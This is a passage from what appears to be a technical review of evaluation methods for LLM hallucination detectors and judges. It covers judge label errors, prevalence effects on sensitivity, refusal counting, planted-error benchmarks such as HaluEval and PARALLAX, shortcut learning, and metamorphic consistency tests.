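Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. With the factual-correctness prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers and 85 of the 134 in its own, and its kappa fell in both cases. On Gemma's answers, its kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.470, but it still missed about half of the hallucinations.

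The team first checked that every judge could apply the factual-correctness rule to six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true extra detail. Llama-3-8B got all six right, so an evaluator who tests a judge on only a few simple examples could still choose one that misses three quarters of the real hallucinations.

Even the best judges did much worse on long answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or word pieces) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The generators' length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and the judges disagreed with the annotator on 20–23% of those.

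Valjakka and colleagues write that all the automatic methods agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. For the three best judges, most of that gap comes from the cut-off answers. Their kappas were between 0.79 and 0.81 on complete answers, compared with 0.83 for the second annotator, and between 0.53 and 0.58 on cut-off answers, compared with 0.75. So for short factual answers, a strong judge with the right prompt is about as good a source of labels as a second person.

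A judge that makes more errors on long answers can distort a comparison between detectors, because many detectors' scores rise or fall with answer length. Word overlap causes the same problem, though the judge's distortion is probably smaller.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The team treated the main annotator's verdicts as the truth throughout and did not resolve the 29 disagreements with the second annotator. It also did not record how often annotators looked things up. Both annotators accepted an answer describing an ancient technique for painting statues called "flesh-toning", a claim that is hard to judge without a search. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be the main annotator's. All the questions were in English with short reference answers, and all three generators were small, so the audit provides little evidence about long documents or current leading models.

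### How a judge's errors lower a detector's sensitivity

An evaluator using a judge's labels measures a detector's sensitivity as the share of judge-flagged answers that the detector also flags. When hallucinations are rare, many of the judge's flags are false alarms. A good detector does not flag those answers, and the evaluator counts each one as a miss.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an older, imperfect one. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a formula for the result. Let *h* be the prevalence. Let *d* be the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity), and let *j* and *g* be the same two rates for the judge. If the detector's errors are independent of the judge's once the true label is fixed, then

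measured sensitivity = [*h* *d* *j* + (1 − *h*) *f* *g*] / [*h* *j* + (1 − *h*) *g*].

The denominator is the share of all answers that the judge flags. The numerator is the share that both the judge and the detector flag, whether rightly or wrongly.

Suppose the detector and the judge both have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations. The judge flags 95 of the 100 hallucinations and 45 of the 900 sound answers, 140 in all. The detector flags about 90 of those 95 and about two of those 45. Measured against the judge's labels, its sensitivity is therefore about 92/140, or 66%, instead of the true 95%. Its measured specificity is 94.5%, close to the true 95%.

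Measured sensitivity depends strongly on the prevalence of hallucinations. With the same detector and judge, it is about 90% when half the answers are hallucinations, 50% when 5% are, and 27% when 1.7% are, as in the *HalluPeer* reviews.

Subtracting the true sensitivity from the formula shows that the shortfall is

(1 − *h*) *g* (*d* − *f*) / [*h* *j* + (1 − *h*) *g*],

which is zero for a useful detector only if the judge never raises a false alarm. In the example, improving the judge's sensitivity from 95% to 99% would raise the detector's measured sensitivity only from 66% to 67%. Improving the judge's specificity by the same amount would raise it to 87%. For rare hallucinations, it is therefore much more important that a judge accepts sound answers than that it catches every bad one.

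Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by simulation in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. They studied radiology, where researchers use language models to turn written reports into labels for testing image-reading software. At 10% prevalence, a perfect image reader appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53% when the labeller had perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity, which matches the formula. The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to a labeller with 95% specificity, but that must be a slip, because the formula then gives 67% to 69% across the labeller sensitivities they simulated.

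A perfect detector's measured sensitivity equals the judge's precision. In the Helsinki audit's four-prompt experiment, GPT-5-mini's precision on the 900 answers was 59% with the short faithfulness prompt and 86% with the structured factual-correctness prompt. A perfect detector would therefore have seemed to miss two in five hallucinations with the first set of labels and one in seven with the second. If the judge kept the same error rates at 5% prevalence, the detector's measured sensitivity would be about 29%, even with the structured prompt.

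These calculations assume independent errors. Subtil and colleagues show that when the detector and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the measured sensitivity rises by an amount that depends on how strongly the two programs' verdicts are correlated among hallucinations and among sound answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, the two programs could overlap on as few as 90 of the judge's 140 flags, for a measured sensitivity of 64%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would overlap on all 140, and the detector would appear perfect. The labels alone aren't enough to tell where in this range a detector falls.

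A judge and a detector are likely to share mistakes when both are language models. Across the three generators, the four commercial judges with the factual-correctness prompt agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.78) than with the human annotator (about 0.71). Either the judges share some errors or they are right together in some cases where the annotator is wrong. An evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and correct for them. To check whether the judge's errors are independent of the detector's, the evaluator needs answers that people, the judge and the detector have all labelled.

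### How to count refusals

A refusal neither makes a false claim nor matches the reference answer, and researchers have handled refusals in at least three ways.

Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on answers from some language models and tests it on others. It labels answers that openly abstain as truthful. The Helsinki annotators also accepted "I am not sure". In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) left refusals out of a test with short factual questions. This removed 233 of the 2,000 answers from one generator, Llama 2 7B.

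This choice can decide which of two detectors looks better. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and that 100 of the 950 sound answers are refusals. Detector A catches 45 of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 35 sound answers, none of which are refusals. Detector B gives the same verdicts, except that it flags all 100 refusals.

| Refusals count as | Sensitivity of A | Specificity of A | Sensitivity of B | Specificity of B |
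|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 30% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Sound answers | 90% | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| Neither (left out) | 90% | 96% | 90% | 96% |

B is far ahead under the first rule, A is ahead under the second, and they tie under the third. Leaving refusals out is the fairest way to compare how well detectors spot false claims, but it hides how often the generator fails to answer. An evaluator should therefore also report the refusal rate.

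In another test, Agnimo and colleagues asked generators about things that do not exist, so the only right answer was a refusal. They counted an answer as an error if it accepted the false premise. Llama 2 7B made that error in 1,928 of 2,000 cases.

### How rankings change from task to task

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators, which are scores meant to rise when a generator is unsure of its answer. They ran 45 of them on all four of the following tasks:

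- In RAGTruth, generators work from supplied documents. An answer is an error if human annotators marked any part of it as unsupported or contradicted.
- In PreciseWikiQA, generators answer short factual questions from memory. An answer is an error if an LLM judge finds that it does not match the reference answer.
- In LongWiki, generators write long answers. A judge checks each claim against Wikipedia, and an answer is an error if it scores too low on a mix of accuracy and number of supported claims.
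- In NonExistentRefusal, generators face questions about invented things. An answer is an error if it does not reject the premise.

The generators were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of older answers. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the three generators, for answer length and four of the estimators. AttentionScore uses the generator's internal attention weights. Claim-Conditioned Probability depends on whether the generator's other likely word choices would have changed the meaning. LUQ uses only text and measures how much ten sampled answers support one another.

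| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

LUQ is among the best estimators on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki but does worse than guessing on RAGTruth. AttentionScore shows nearly the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a detector for a document-based product by its results on short factual questions could easily pick one that does worse than guessing in that product.

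The team compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For a given generator, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so a pair of estimators came out in the same order on two tasks about 55% of the time. Switching generators within a task changed the rankings less, with taus of 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

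Agnimo and colleagues conclude that the definition of an error mainly explains the differences between tasks. Their evidence cannot separate its effect from those of other factors, because the tasks also differ in their questions, source material and answer lengths. Changing the labels within a task had little effect on how the estimators ranked. On RAGTruth, the rankings were much the same for contradictions as for unsupported additions, and on the other three tasks they remained stable when a Qwen model replaced the Llama judge. A better-controlled test would score the same detectors on the same answers under both definitions from the Helsinki audit.

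Answer length is the clearest case where the definition of an error itself probably matters. On RAGTruth, one bad passage makes the whole answer an error, which counts against long answers. For Llama 2 13B, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. On LongWiki, an answer needs at least 11 supported claims to pass, so a short answer with ten claims, all of them true, counts as an error. Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims from Llama 2 13B and 37% of those from the 7B version, yet 86% of the larger model's answers counted as errors, compared with 74% of the smaller model's, because the larger model made about half as many claims per answer.

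## Planted errors: testing detectors on artificial hallucinations

Evaluators can plant errors in correct answers, so that they know where the errors are. A person, a program or a language model inserts a falsehood into an answer, and the evaluator runs the detector on both versions. For example, if a contract gives customers 30 days to pay and the correct answer repeats this, changing "30" to "60" creates a labeled hallucination. Planting errors also avoids the need to search for real ones, which are rare. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, people would have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100, but a language model can write 100 in minutes.

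These labels can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and that the answers assumed to be correct may contain errors. A bigger problem is that detectors may identify planted errors by features that real hallucinations lack.

### Building HaluEval

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, used ChatGPT to plant errors in 30,000 examples from existing datasets, with 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and news summaries. For question answering, they worked in three steps:

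1. ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and some background text, and had to write a plausible but false answer. The prompt described four ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the background text or misunderstanding the question. It allowed the false answer about five words more than the right one.
2. ChatGPT wrote another false answer after receiving the same instructions piece by piece in a conversation.
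3. ChatGPT saw both false answers and had to choose the better one, which went into the dataset.

One question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and the planted wrong answer is "Labour Party".

These errors were hard for 2023 models to detect. ChatGPT judged only 62.6% of the question-answering examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But a detector trained on labelled examples could succeed without judging the facts. The right answers came from an existing dataset and the false ones from ChatGPT, so the detector could learn to distinguish the two sources. Length could also reveal the label, since a false answer with five extra words is easy to spot when the right answer is one word.

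HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels, 977 of which contain hallucinations. A detector that never flags anything would be right on 80.5% of these responses, and none of the 11 models that Li and colleagues tested on them was more accurate.

### Planted and natural errors compared

Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part and on natural errors, which models had made without being asked to. These came from TRIVIA+, a small dataset called Dolly, and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers from six models, and two people independently checked each one for faithfulness to the supplied documents.

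In the table, SelfCheckGPT samples three more answers from a language model and measures how much they contradict the answer being tested. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reads the source document. The fine-tuned detector is a Mistral 7B model trained on labelled examples from the same dataset.

| Detector | F1, HaluEval | F1, RAGTruth | F1, TRIVIA+ | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, RAGTruth | AUROC, TRIVIA+ |
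|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |

Every detector has an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors, including those in Dolly. Chen and colleagues conclude that planted errors are easier to detect.

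For the LLM judge, though, the F1 gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth comes from prevalence, the share of answers that are hallucinations. That share is half in HaluEval, but the judge's precision, recall and accuracy on RAGTruth imply that it is about 18% in that test set. Precision and F1 both fall when hallucinations are rarer. On a balanced version of RAGTruth, the judge's F1 would be about 0.83, which matches its score on HaluEval. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is slightly higher on RAGTruth.

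The other detectors do show a gap. The fine-tuned model's AUROC falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+, as we would expect if it had learned HaluEval's style. SelfCheckGPT drops from about 0.91 to 0.58 on RAGTruth. That may be because planted answers usually contradict the right answer, which a strong model would produce when sampled, while most natural errors in RAGTruth are unsupported additions.

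HaluEval also doesn't test detectors on long documents, since its longest source text has 1,557 characters. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones, and the fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Some of the drop could again come from differences in the prevalence of hallucinations, which Chen and colleagues do not report by length.

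In *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a score as depending on both the detector and the benchmark. They sort benchmarks by provenance, or how the errors arose. Natural errors arise in ordinary use. Semi-natural errors are a model's own mistakes under conditions that make mistakes likely, such as when a benchmark withholds a document the model needs. Synthetic errors, like HaluEval's, reflect the procedure that created them, so they warn that results on these errors may not carry over to real failures. They base this warning on how benchmarks are built and did not test it. By their definitions, even TRIVIA+ is partly semi-natural, because its team selected questions that were likely to produce hallucinations.

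### PARALLAX and its text-only control

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues more broadly that flaws in popular benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. The paper covers 22 methods, 12 open models and six datasets, but it runs all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests the other 11 models with only four methods on two datasets.

Most of the methods read a model's internal states while it processes an answer. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, supply ready-made right and wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as containing freely generated answers that were labelled afterwards.

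Their text-only control uses no language model. It turns each text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more, and takes the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common:

score = cos(weights of the hallucinated answer, weights of the reference answer).

The control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that a detector with a similar score may be responding only to wording.

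The control's score of 0.98 doesn't show that HaluEval's false answers can be recognised from their wording alone. The formula gives one number per question, so the right and wrong answers to a question would get the same score and the control could not separate them. The team may have compared each answer with the reference instead. But then a right answer identical to the reference would always score 1, and the control should have been nearly perfect on the other paired datasets too. It scored 0.71 on the medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Either way, the control uses the reference answer, which a detector would not normally have.

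Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify the control by saying that HaluEval puts both answers in the same prompt. But in the standard test by Li and colleagues, the model sees only one answer, chosen at random. If both answers were in the prompt, the leak came from the set-up in *PARALLAX*.

The table shows some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, which is the team's own method, and SAPLMA are classifiers trained on internal states.

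| Method | Trained on labels | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only control | No | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |

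A re-run of DRIFT is more direct evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's original answers to 0.62 on newly generated answers to the same questions. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not report who or what labelled the new answers, and two other tables list DRIFT's original HaluEval score as 0.91 and 0.64.

They also report that every method without labelled training data fell to near chance on the freely generated answers. That is roughly true on RAGTruth, but MIND and HaloScope scored 0.67 on HaluBench. Several methods may also have failed because of how the answers were sampled. SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE look for differences among ten sampled answers, but according to the appendix, all text was generated at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. If that included the samples, the ten answers would have been nearly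 identical. INSIDE's score of exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets fits this explanation.

### Who wrote and who labelled the answers

Niu and colleagues collected the RAGTruth answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detector, lists the same six models and mentions a later extension with answers from Llama-3-8B, which is not among the 12 either.

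The human labels apply only to those stored answers. If Llama-3.3-70B read them, its internal states show how it processes another model's text. If it wrote new answers, those answers have no labels. Either way, the results don't show whether a model's internal states reveal its own hallucinations. Belikova and Rykov say that evaluators should report when one model reads another's output, because this changes the signal. The signal can still be useful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues found in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that classifiers trained on one model's internal states could detect hallucinations in other models' answers.

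Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and treat this as the limit of what detectors can achieve on a benchmark without flaws. But their table lists activation variance at 0.78 and PRISM at 0.39, both outside that range. The test set is also small, at 100 of the 500 answers. On a set that size, a detector that guesses will score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 19 of 20 tests.

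Text-based detectors do much better on RAGTruth. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge reached 0.825 and the fine-tuned model 0.871 on the question-answering part. Natural errors in RAGTruth are therefore detectable, although the methods in *PARALLAX* mostly missed them.

A different weakness of the HaluBench results is that the labels come from an automated LLM judge made by Patronus AI, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu. DRIFT and SAPLMA were trained on such labels, so their score of 0.91 measures how well they predict the judge's verdicts. The text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper's text gives about 0.50. HaluBench may also resemble planted data more than RAGTruth does, since a version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench and 0.507 on RAGTruth.

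### Shortcuts in natural errors

A detector can also score above chance on natural errors without checking responses against their sources. RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing restaurants and bars from structured data. Hallucinations appear in 69% of the descriptions, compared with about 30% of the responses for the other two tasks, so a detector could beat chance by flagging every description.

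Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that flags every business description as hallucinated and flags nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71 on Llama 2 7B's answers. ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads internal states, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version, and SAPLMA scored 0.70. The rule is useless within a single task, and there ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. A simple classifier could identify the business-description task perfectly from the model's internal states, so a detector trained on all three tasks can easily learn this shortcut.

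Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on questions from SQuAD. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Simple classifiers on Llama 2 7B's internal states had scored 0.64 to 0.69 within RAGTruth's tasks. The states therefore carried some information about hallucinations in those tasks, but what the classifiers learned did not transfer to SQuAD.

A detector can also use a shortcut by recognising which model wrote an answer. In the counts by Niu and colleagues, OpenAI's two models hallucinated much less than the four open ones. Ranking all the RAGTruth answers by task and by whether an OpenAI model wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.81. Within the question-answering part, ranking by writer alone gives about 0.69, so the fine-tuned model's 0.871 could partly come from recognising the writer's style.

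### From planted errors to real ones

The best evidence in favour of planted errors comes from *HalluPeer*, which used a language model to rewrite individual sentences in real peer reviews so that they contained a specified type of error, such as a wrong number or a misattributed result. An automatic check discarded rewrites that meant the same as the original, but it did not test whether the new sentence was false, so some planted errors may be legitimate criticism.

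The team trained detectors on planted errors in ICLR 2024 reviews and tested them on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations without seeing any detector's output. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20, but also flagged 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Its precision was 20/272, or about 7%. Separately, experts checked 200 flags on other real reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%.

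Such a detector could still be useful for screening, because people would have to read only 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But the test included only 20 real errors, so the detector's true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Training on planted errors helped, since the same model without it found 19 of the 20 and raised 337 false alarms. However, Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, found 17 and raised three false alarms, for a precision of 85%.

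Detectors' results on planted errors were a poor predictor of their performance on real ones. The next table compares four detectors on planted and real errors in NeurIPS reviews. The false-positive rates for the planted test are calculated from the reported precision and recall, given errors in half the reviews.

| Detector | Sensitivity, planted | False-positive rate, planted | Sensitivity, real | False-positive rate, real |
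|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 61% | 36% | 95% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 92% | about 80% | 100% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 85% | 13% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 87% | 11% | 80% | 23% |

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B has the best average of sensitivity and specificity on planted errors and the worst on real ones. Its last place is uncertain because it depends on a few of the 20 real errors. The false-positive rates, which are more reliable, roughly doubled for both fine-tuned detectors. For the larger one, precision fell from 87% on planted errors to 7% on real ones, mostly because real errors are rare. Even if its false-positive rate had stayed at 13%, its precision would have been only about 12%.

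### Measuring what a labelling pipeline misses

Planted errors can also test the system that supplies the labels. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers as supported or not. Checking the flagged entities by hand would show how many were flagged wrongly, but not how many errors the pipeline had missed. To estimate that number, the team paraphrased 100 Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 known errors, and ran the pipeline on the altered passages.

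The pipeline found 729 of the planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At these rates, if one entity in ten were wrong, only about 36% of the pipeline's flags would be correct. In a separate check on 50 entities, a person agreed with the pipeline's labels 84% of the time.

Using planted errors this way is safer than using them to rank trained detectors, because the pipeline was not given planted examples whose style it could learn. The 80.6% is still an estimate for errors in Wikipedia-like text. A model's own fabrications may concern obscure people or cases that a web search finds little about, and the pipeline could do better or worse on those.

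### Controls for a planted-error test

A test with planted errors needs several controls:

- People should check a random sample of both versions, to confirm that the planted statements are false and the originals are sound.
- The model that inserts the errors should also rewrite the sound answers without changing their meaning. Otherwise the label coincides with who wrote the text.
- The evaluator should run simple baselines on the same answers, including answer length, task type and a classifier trained on the answer text alone. Such a classifier sees neither the question nor the source, so if it does well, something other than a check against the source is giving the label away.
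- A trained detector should face errors from a different inserting model and a different dataset. When the *HalluPeer* team changed only the inserting model, F1 moved by just 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which rules out dependence on one model's quirks but not on features that all such rewrites share.
- For a detector that reads internal states, the evaluator should report which model wrote the answers and which model's states the detector read.
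- The test should include some natural errors, with sensitivity and specificity reported separately, so that a reader can work out the precision at the prevalence they expect.

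## Consistency tests: changing the input and watching the verdict

Planted errors are useful because evaluators know their labels. Evaluators can also test a detector on two inputs whose labels they don't know, as long as they know how the two verdicts should relate. For example, if two answers to a question mean the same thing, a detector that flags only one of them has made a mistake.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest can be impractical, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug.

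A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. If some inputs satisfy a condition *P*, then their true outputs must satisfy a condition *Q*:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

A tester can detect an error without knowing the true outputs *y*. If a model's outputs violate the consistency condition *Q*, at least one of them must be wrong. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

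The method takes little manual work because, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*, a person has to write each relation only once, and a computer can then apply it to any number of inputs.

### Testing a detector on a company policy

Suppose a company's policy includes the sentence "The free trial lasts 14 days" (adapted from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RT4CHART*). A customer asks how long the trial is, and the chatbot answers with that exact sentence. The detector reads the policy, question and answer, and returns a risk score.

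| Change | Effect on a good detector's score |
|---|---|
| Reword the answer as "You can try it free for two weeks" | None |
| Add a sentence about office hours to the policy | None |
| Delete the sentence about 14 days from the policy | Rises |
| Start with the answer "30 days" and correct it to "14 days" | Falls |

In an invariance test, the tester rewords the answer or adds irrelevant text, and the score should stay the same. In a directional test, the tester deletes the evidence or corrects the error, and the score should move in a particular direction. Scores can vary slightly between runs, so the tester also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

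The deletion test applies only to detectors that judge faithfulness to a source. Deleting the sentence from the source doesn't change the fact that the trial lasts 14 days, so a detector of factual errors has no reason to raise its score.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) applies similar tests to six programs that score how well a summary matches its source. People had found and corrected errors in some summaries, and GPT-4 reworded summaries without changing their meaning. Correcting the errors barely changed QuestEval's scores. Some other programs' scores changed more after rewording than after corrections. Only GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt consistently distinguished the two kinds of edit.

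GPT-4o-mini did worse when the source contradicted what it had learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, and in about 3% of cases it scored a true claim that the article didn't support above one that it did, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. A company with unusual policies might want to include this test.

In an earlier consistency test, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) deleted parts of the evidence given to three fact-checking models. The models detected that the evidence was no longer sufficient 63% of the time when a date was missing, but only 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing.

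Sometimes the right relation depends on what the score means. Most of the programs that Ramprasad and Wallace tested gave a faulty summary a much better score after someone appended random sentences from the source. They treat this as a flaw, since the error is still there. But in RAGAS, a popular set of metrics for systems that answer from retrieved documents, a rise would be correct. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, define faithfulness as

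*F* = number of supported statements / number of statements.

A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the documents. The score is the share of statements that are supported, so an answer with one supported and one unsupported statement scores 0.5. Adding eight statements copied from the source raises the score to 0.9. That is correct for a measure of how much of the answer is supported, but a detector meant to flag any answer containing a false statement should not change its verdict.

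A directional test can also have several steps. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase correct answers and then add errors in four stages. In one answer, the date of the US Declaration of Independence becomes August 5, 1776, and then August 5, 1781. A good metric should rank the five versions from most to least correct. RAGAS's factual-correctness metric, which compares an answer's claims with those in a reference answer, followed this order better than LLM judges did.

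### When the test is wrong

A violation may come from a flaw in the test, for example because a paraphrase changed the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and 18% of the tests produced violations. They checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. If that sample is typical, about 11% of all the tests exposed a real fault.

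*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) is the closest work to metamorphic testing of hallucination detectors. An AI agent reads the description of a scoring program and writes tests for it. Another model then checks that each relation suits the program's purpose, that the edited text contains the intended change, and that the relation holds for that text. Only 57% of the potential test cases passed all three checks.

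Ludwick and Hsiao compared their tailored tests with a fixed library from *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which includes changes to formatting, wording and length. They ran both sets on 11 LLM judges of faithfulness and ranked the judges by the share of tests passed in each set. They also ranked the judges by AUROC on FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. The Spearman correlation with the FaithBench ranking was 0.852 for the tailored tests and 0.100 for the fixed library, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

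Good and bad judges passed similarly high shares of the fixed tests. The fixed set had only 55 valid cases and the tailored set had 165, which may explain part of the difference in results. Even so, passing tests of formatting and wording seems to be weak evidence that a judge can recognise a hallucination.

### Testing the answering system instead

Researchers also apply metamorphic relations to the generator's answers. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses them to build a detector, which itself needs evaluating. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) uses them to test whole question-answering systems that retrieve the document chunks most similar to a question and have a language model answer from them.

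Kim and colleagues altered the system in 11 ways. Six add noise to the text: unrelated sentences, code fragments, garbled sentences, on-topic filler, typos, or statements that contradict the source. Three change how the documents are divided into chunks, and two change the retrieval settings. Eight of the 11 also work on text the system has already retrieved, which makes 19 altered cases per question. With 300 questions from each of five datasets, that gives 28,500 cases.

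In one case, the system correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in marathon training was "a minor ankle sprain". After the chunk boundaries moved, it answered that the obstacle was balancing training with a full-time job. This violated the relation because the documents had not changed. In another case, the team added a false statement about a yoga studio's new classes, and the system gave its old answer. This was also a violation because its relation requires the answer to reflect the new text.

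Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on which of the five datasets was used and whether the alteration came before or after retrieval. Contradictory statements caused the most violations, up to 27.6% on one dataset.

The method relies on an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, which also answered the questions. The judge received the question, the retrieved text, information about the alteration, and the answers before and after it. It judged whether the evidence needed for the answer survived the alteration, and whether the two answers were related as they should be. For the four financial datasets, where the answers are numbers, the method checked the relation between the answers by comparing them directly instead of using the judge. A refusal counted as a violation if the evidence had survived, and as a pass otherwise.

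Two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs from RepLiQA, the dataset with written answers, and each agreed with the judge on 93–95% of verdicts. Only four of the 100 cases were violations, so this is a weak test of whether the reported violations are reliable. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judge accepted two answers as equivalent when people thought they differed, so it may have missed some violations.

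### Is the comparison with RAGAS even-handed?

Kim and colleagues then used reference answers to check which altered cases were real faults. Their method had an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on each financial dataset. The best of four RAGAS metrics reached 0.570 on RepLiQA, and none of the four exceeded 0.176 on the financial datasets.

This comparison of two ways to detect wrong answers is not even-handed, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before any alteration. Comparing the new answer with the original was therefore almost the same as checking it against the reference answer. For a numerical answer whose evidence survived the alteration, the two checks are identical. Kim and colleagues say they expected the perfect scores for this reason.

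The RepLiQA result is more informative because written answers can be misjudged. But the evidence had survived in about 88% of the RepLiQA cases, so the two checks were closely related there too.

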